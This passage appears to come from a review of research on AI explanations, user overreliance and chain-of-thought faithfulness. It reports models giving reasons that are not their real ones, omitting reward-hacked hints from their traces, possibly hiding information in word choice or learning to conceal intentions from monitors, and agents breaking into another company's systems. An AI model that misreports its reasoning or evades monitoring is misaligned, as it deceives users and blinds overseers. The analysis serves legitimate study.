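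In 300 comparisons, people preferred the better answer 84 times (28%) without explanations and 165 times (55%) with them. In 69 cases, they switched from the weaker answer to the better one. Links between individual statements and their sources caused 27 of these switches, lists of supporting passages caused 23, and notes about missing topics caused 19.

This is a large improvement in choosing between two answers, but the explanations came close to telling people which one to choose. The explanations were always truthful, which a system can't guarantee if it can't detect its own faults. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Participants always saw the version without explanations first, so some may have guessed what the study was about. Łajewska and Balog measured which answer people said they trusted, not whether they would act on it.

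Even with the warnings, people did not prefer the better answer in almost half the comparisons. Some preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others saw no point in sources for a matter of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

### Explanations that cite evidence

An explanation can also quote its evidence, so the user doesn't have to open the source. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this at two quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI systems. For one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

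Human teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw two AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. An AI picked at random from the two was right 59.4% of the time. Teams rarely abandoned a right answer for an AI's wrong one. When an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, a team had the same answer as one AI but switched to the other AI's correct answer because, as one player put it, "I trust [System 1's] citation more".

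Players could check such an explanation against a question they had just heard. But Gor and colleagues also found that players responded to the appearance of evidence. They measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations and tested how well each predicted whether the answer was right and whether players chose it. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were among the best signs that an answer was right. Players' choices followed more superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question. Only one feature, how well the explanation rested on evidence in the question, was among the top six predictors of both right answers and players' choices.

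The study can't show that citing clues caused people to switch, because nobody assigned the explanations at random. An AI that can cite the right clue may also be answering an easier question. Players gave an AI's explanation as the reason for only about 4% of their decisions, compared with 55% for the AIs' agreement with each other.

Players made good use of agreement between two AIs, which helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. But when both AIs made the same mistake, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. Decisions that relied on the AIs' confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the systems, so 90% from one was not equivalent to 90% from another. In a different part of the game, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ.

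The players also got better at this with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, teams went from picking the right one 27% of the time to 75% over the rounds. Because they kept finding out who had been right, they learned something about their AIs' strengths that no single explanation contained.

### Making people think first

If people don't check explanations, designers can change the procedure to make people more likely to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such changes in *To Trust or to Think*: people had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or choose whether to see it. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) reports that these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that people rated the most effective ones lowest.

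People who have already committed to an answer may reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. In Cohen and colleagues' visual-puzzle experiment, each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds that people would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. This confidence helps when the first answer is right, but it makes people less likely to accept a correction when they are wrong.

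Thinking first may not protect people much when the texts are longer. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 34 employees of a large company to edit AI-written answers to questions about topics such as parental leave and travel rules. Half of the answers contained claims that the company's documents didn't support. On half of their tasks, participants had to write their own answer first, had to read the document first, or saw highlights on the document's sentences that were most similar to the AI's answer.

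These measures improved the overall quality of the answers but did not significantly reduce the harm done by the AI's false claims. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to the end, even when the two conflicted. In a yes-or-no task, they would have had to choose between them. People who sometimes had to write their own answer first also used more of the AI's text on the tasks where they didn't have to, perhaps to save effort. The study had only 34 people divided among three designs, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

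### Showing explanations only when they are needed

Explanations may also help more at some times than at others. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked each participant to solve 30 problems with a simulated AI. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictional patients. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

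Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they accepted its next diagnosis. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust ratings can fail to reflect an AI's overall accuracy, since one recent mistake may put someone off an AI that is usually right.

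Srinivasan and Thomason therefore gave some participants an explanation in favour of the AI's answer only when their trust was below 5. At those times, they rejected right advice 13 to 31% less often than people who never saw explanations, and their final decisions were 10 to 19% more accurate. Their acceptance of wrong advice did not rise by as much. When participants always saw explanations, the benefits were smaller, and the doctors became less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who saw many misleading explanations stopped believing any of them.

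Other participants read reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8. This reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 23% and made decisions 8 to 20% more accurate. Seeing arguments on both sides had made DeepSeek R1's users more sceptical of right answers as well as wrong ones, but these participants saw the reasons for doubt only when they were inclined to trust the AI too much. The benefit was again smaller when the reasons were always shown.

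The researchers' main measure is the share of wrong advice that people accepted plus the share of right advice that they rejected. Subtracting this total from 100% gives discernment. In a final experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from a real language model, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. At moments of very low or very high trust, when a person's first answer differed from the model's, the total was 83.5% without explanations and 68.2% with explanations chosen to suit the person's trust. Discernment therefore rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

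This is among the best results for any form of transparency, but part of the effect may come from waiting. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. In another experiment, a ten-second pause after the AI's advice, with no explanation, reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice didn't help. The AI was doing no extra thinking, so the message gave users nothing to judge the answer by.

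The comparisons may also be biased. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to conditions at random, but compared them at moments when their trust was low or high. The explanations could have affected who reached those moments, so the people compared may have differed between conditions.

The method would also be hard to copy in a real system, because it relied on users rating their trust after every answer and on the right answer being available immediately. When the researchers instead tried to infer trust from the course of the interaction, their best estimate correlated only 0.51 with people's own ratings.

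### How often does ordinary use allow this?

Transparency helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if what the system shows contains a sign of error when the answer is wrong, and the user looks at it and understands it. Suppose that sources contradict an AI's wrong answers 80% of the time, that users open the sources 28% of the time, and that users who open them notice a contradiction 90% of the time. Users would then catch 0.80 × 0.28 × 0.90, or about 20%, of the mistakes. Doubling how often users open the sources would raise this to about 40%, while sources that contradicted every wrong answer would raise it only to about 25%.

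Users also need a better alternative to the AI's advice. The people predicting incomes knew when the AI was unsure, but their own guesses were no better than the AI's. Someone who finds that an official table contradicts a chatbot's claim can use the table's figure instead.

No study here measures how often transparency helps people tell right answers from wrong ones outside experiments. Checking is easiest when the user is looking up a fact, because she can often settle the question by reading a sentence in a source she trusts. A programmer can run code an AI has written and see whether it fails. Predictions about people, many medical judgements and questions of taste are much harder to check, because no highlighted phrase or list of reasons can confirm the answer. Many of the tasks for which researchers have designed explanations are of this harder kind.

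Even when ordinary users can check an AI's answer, they often have less reason to do so than participants in experiments. The quiz players heard the right answer after each question and learned which AI to believe, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may see a plausible answer with links beneath it and not find out for months, if ever, whether it was right.

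## Can false explanations win trust, and what should developers do about it?

False explanations can win trust that people would withhold if they knew how a system worked. Some studies have tested explanations that misdescribe the system, and others have tested explanations that argue for false claims about the world. Language models can misdescribe their own decisions without anyone intending it, so developers have to decide whether to show users reasons that may not be the real ones.

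### A reason that doesn't match the decision

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas about a car that will hit one of two groups of pedestrians. In one, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on. Its stated reason was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which killed the men again.

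A model that followed this principle would have driven straight on both times, so the principle, though plausible and widely held, can't fully explain the choice. Someone who saw only the first answer couldn't have known this. GPT-5.2 answered each version once, so the reversal could be partly chance, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong, because it may accurately describe the mistaken reasoning that led the model there. *RFEval* (2026), a test of reasoning models, found almost no relationship between how accurate models were and how faithfully their answers followed their stated reasoning. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the correlation was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31. A model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its stated reasons are its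 real ones.

### A bail model that used race

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that people would reject if they understood it, then created explanations that hid what they would object to. The model predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime, to help with bail decisions, in which US judges decide whether a defendant can go free until trial.

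First, 47 law students looked at 37 facts about defendants and said which ones such a model should use. They most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but not jail time or failures to appear. It was right about 83% of the time.

They also produced three explanations, each a set of if-then rules that imitated the model and matched its predictions for at least 97% of defendants. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

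| What students saw | Race and gender included | Jail and court record included | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

The percentages imply about ten people in each group, so 9.1% was one person out of eleven. Even with groups of eleven and nine, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between the model itself and the third explanation less than once in 1,000 experiments. The students' comments also suggest that most of them decided by looking for race and gender.

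Rules that leave out race can imitate a model that uses race, because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information. In the simplest case that Lakkaraju and Bastani analyse, two facts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always have the same value. The model answers "yes" whenever *x*₂ is zero or more, but according to the explanation it does so whenever *x*₁ is zero or more. The two agree on every case, although the model never uses *x*₁. Researchers call this agreement fidelity, and many methods for explaining complex models try to maximise it, but even perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee that an explanation describes how the model reaches its answers.

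Every group in the experiment saw the model's rules or an explanation, so the results can't show whether the misleading explanations raised trust above what it would have been with neither. They do show that students who saw these explanations trusted the model far more than they would have if they had seen its rules. This trust was undeserved because the model violated the students' own standards of fairness, not because it made many mistakes. The students' answers were also hypothetical and didn't affect anyone's bail.

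Students who read the second explanation, which honestly mentioned race and gender, rejected the model about as often as those who saw the model itself. Getting an explanation didn't win them over, even though it included the two facts they wanted alongside the two they didn't.

Six more students used an interactive tool that could show, for example, how the model made predictions for defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but letting users ask questions might help because, as long as the answers are honest, they can look for problems that a developer could choose to leave out of a single explanation.

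### Arguments for false headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations that support a falsehood. They asked 589 people in the United States to rate how true news headlines seemed, from 1 to 5. After each rating, people saw feedback from an AI system, which was sometimes wrong, and they could then change their answer. Some saw only a label of true or false for the headline, while others also saw a reason.

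The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a headline and had it complete a sentence that began "This is true because" or "This is false because", regardless of whether the headline was true. They then kept the most relevant and least repetitive explanations, so people saw better ones than GPT-3 usually produced.

Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Explanations therefore increased the effect of wrong labels by over 40%, but the labels still caused most of the harm, as the biased predictions did in Jabbour and colleagues' study of clinicians.

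Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. They had not planned this comparison, and their measure of persuasion makes the conclusion doubtful. They compared how far people moved from their first rating, in either direction. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down three after a deceptive one. Deceptive explanations could therefore produce larger changes just because they contradict what people already believe. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022), which reports an earlier experiment with 128 people, makes only the weaker claim in its title.

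The logic of an explanation also mattered, at least for false headlines. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label is right. Suppose an AI labels as true the false headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The explanation that vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than any other source would be valid but untrue. The explanation that they use a lot of electricity would be invalid, because it could be true even if the headline were false.

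People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. Explanations had added about that much to belief, so an invalid argument may have been no more persuasive than a label with no explanation. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. The result for false headlines had a *p*-value of 0.02 and came from a small set of headlines, so it needs repeating. It fits Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which contradictions in an explanation helped people reject wrong answers.

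People who scored higher on a test of careful thinking were not detectably better at resisting the deceptive explanations. People who said they knew more about a headline's subject were somewhat more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation, although they may have overestimated their knowledge.

People who trusted the AI more were more easily swayed by wrong labels, but there was no sign that trust increased the extra effect of the explanations. The explanations may have persuaded people by their arguments rather than by making the AI seem trustworthy. GPT-3 had not classified the headlines, so the explanations didn't show how any system worked. The experiment is better evidence about the effect of fluent arguments than about transparency, but a reader who sees "This is false because" can't easily tell a fluent argument from a real account of how the system reached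 its answer.

### Do people notice false reasons?

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant's help. The suggestions came in eleven styles. Some had no reason, some had a reason before or after the headline, and some had a reason the researchers had told the model to make up.

When people judged the suggestions one at a time, their trust did not differ significantly between styles. It averaged close to 4 out of 5, even for suggestions with made-up reasons. When they ranked suggestions side by side, they trusted those with made-up reasons less than those with ordinary reasons, but more than those that came only with a claim that the assistant had thought carefully. Some participants disliked that claim, so its low rank may not mean that any reason is better than none.

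Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can spot misleading reasons when they have others to compare them with, but are poor at it otherwise. This matters because chatbots usually show one answer at a time. However, the researchers assumed without testing that the ordinary reasons were faithful. In the side-by-side comparison, people may have noticed that a made-up reason was irrelevant or odd, not that it misdescribed the model. A plausible, relevant but unfaithful reason, like GPT-5.2's principle about active measures, would be much harder to spot.

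### Is displayed reasoning faithful?

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biases to language models' prompts, for instance by including sample questions whose right answer was always in the same position. The biases changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned them and gave other reasons instead.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied a similar method to models trained to write long reasoning traces. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a user's opinion about the answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint has presumably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1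 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length isn't a sign of faithfulness.

Anthropic's researchers also tried training that rewarded models for right answers. This made traces modestly more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training instead led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, this appeared in their traces less than 2% of the time.

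Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. When a hint changed their answers, the models mentioned it at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did. DeepSeek's newer V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate, so the low figures from 2025 don't apply to every reasoning model.

A keyword search found that about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them did. Someone who reads only the answer would therefore usually miss the hint's influence. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it, but they may instead leave it out because answers are shorter.

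These percentages also depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Young reports that three methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on a user's opinion, agreement between methods could be little better than chance. These differences make it risky to rank models with similar scores, but they are too small to explain a gap of almost 60 points between traces and answers.

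Few users plant misleading hints in their questions, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions too. A model might, for instance, answer "yes" to two opposite questions and justify each answer with a different line of reasoning. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

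### What explanations do reveal

Mayne and colleagues make a more favourable case, arguing that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model changes its diagnosis of heart disease when only the patient's age changes, its explanation should have mentioned age.

They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients or two employees who differed in one or two details. Five other AI models saw the first case and the tested model's answer, then predicted its answer to the second case. They made these predictions with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

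gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points it could have risen. The gain was between 11% and 37% for every model tested, so the models' explanations did contain information about how they decided.

However, much of that information was available without any special insight into the model. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models, and by less for the other four families. A model's own explanation is therefore slightly more useful than another model's, but most of the benefit comes from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

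In 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The GPT-5.2 dilemma was one of these. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%. The predictors were also AI models, and people might learn more or less from the same text.

The results of the hint tests and the prediction tests can both be right. A model may mention several things that influenced its answer but leave out the one that decided it. A doctor could learn something true from such an explanation and still be unable to predict the model's answer for her next patient.

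Developers' own reports do not settle how faithful the newest models' explanations are. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. It distinguishes reasons a model makes up after settling on an answer from text that helps the model compute but doesn't describe the computation. A model could also hide information in its choice of words. Each problem needs its own test, and none of the three companies reports the full set of tests.

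The results that developers do report are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic consistently finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less faithful than an earlier model in some situations. OpenAI also reported that Astra could control what it wrote in its trace much better than earlier models could. A model would probably need this ability to disguise its reasoning deliberately, though having it doesn't make a trace unfaithful. Outsiders can't easily check any of these results, because the tests are mostly private.

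### Should users see reasons that may be unfaithful?

A developer can unintentionally mislead users with unfaithful reasons. A model trained to write convincing text may produce a convincing reason that isn't the real one, and the user then draws the same false conclusion as she would from a lie. On this view, developers shouldn't present text as the reason for an answer unless they have evidence that it is. Danry and colleagues go further and suggest making developers liable if their safeguards against deceptive output fail.

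How much this matters depends on what the user wants the reasons for. It matters little if she only wants to check an answer, as with the routes through the mazes. But the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study were deciding whether to deploy a model, so they needed to know what information it really used. Anyone who wants to know whether a system discriminates needs to know this too.

Others defend transparency for reasons largely unrelated to users' trust. Auditors need information to find faults, people need reasons to contest a decision, and developers need both to correct their systems. In Kizilcec's study, seeing the individual grades lowered disappointed learners' trust but also gave them something specific to dispute. When transparency exposes a mistake, that counts in its favour even if it also lowers trust.

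Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outside auditors access to raw reasoning traces, because a trace can reveal dangerous behaviour before or while it happens. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said afterwards that its system for monitoring traces would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

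Unfaithful traces can mislead auditors as well as users, so faithfulness still matters. But an incomplete trace can be useful for monitoring if it reveals harmful behaviour often enough for someone to catch it. Auditors can also compare the trace with what the system did.

Making traces more appealing to users could also make them less useful to auditors. Davies and Bearman warn that training a model not to write certain things in its trace may teach it to hide bad intentions instead of giving them up. Training a model to sound more careful or less doubtful might likewise make its traces more reassuring without changing its behavior. It seems safer to leave the trace alone, give auditors access to it and write a separate explanation for users. That explanation would need its own tests, and users should be able to tell that it isn't a record of the model's reasoning.

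In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned whether more trust was the right aim. She was discussing public institutions and professions, not AI. She argued that people should aim to trust only the trustworthy, and that more transparency doesn't guarantee this. It can end secrecy without ending deception, and it can overwhelm people with information they can't assess. In her view, people need information they can check and question.

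By O'Neill's standard, the explanation that led 88% of the law students to approve the bail model failed, and the one that led 90% to reject it succeeded. A survey that measured only trust would have ranked the first one higher. Her argument gives developers a better target, but many users can't check a system themselves. Independent auditors could check it for them, as Afroogh and colleagues propose, but users would then need a way to know whether the auditors deserve their trust.

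These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different readers. Developers have good reason to show auditors everything, including traces that may be unfaithful, because auditors can test what they read. Developers have less reason to show the same material to ordinary users, especially if the product presents it as the reason for an answer and gives users no way to question it.

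### What developers and lawmakers ask for

Anthropic already states some of these aims in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks that Claude's reasoning reflect what really underlies its behaviour, although Claude may explore different ideas before answering. Anthropic also accepts that people will rely on AI for information, as they do on a doctor or an encyclopedia, but wants their trust to depend on how reliable the source is. This is close to Lee and See's definition of appropriate trust.

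Stating an aim doesn't show that a model meets it, and developers sometimes report that their models are getting further from it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that the model's traces were considerably less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models. Davies and Bearman point out that the disclosure drew a lot of criticism, which suggests that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to keep traces useful.

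Training may make models' explanations more honest. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that makes models' reasoning more useful for predicting what they would do in other cases. In one example, the trained model first reasoned towards "yes", then wrote that it was deferring to the user's opinion and answered "no". The training hadn't improved the answer, but a reader could now see that the "no" came from the user rather than from the model's own reasoning.

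The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also enable the people who oversee such a system to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

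The Act therefore treats transparency as a way to support appropriate use, not to increase trust. But it sets no test for whether an explanation is faithful, and a warning about automation bias won't help an overseer who has nothing to check a plausible explanation against. A company could give its users clear reasons that leave out what decided the case, as the bail model's explanations did, without the company or the users noticing.

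Developers could measure the harm such omissions do by combining the two kinds of research described here. Hint tests produce many wrong answers caused by a hint, and only some of the traces mention the hint. Researchers could show people answers with both kinds of trace, along with the same answers without a trace, and record how often people accept each. None of the experiments here has done this, so nobody yet knows how often people accept a wrong answer because its trace omits the hint.
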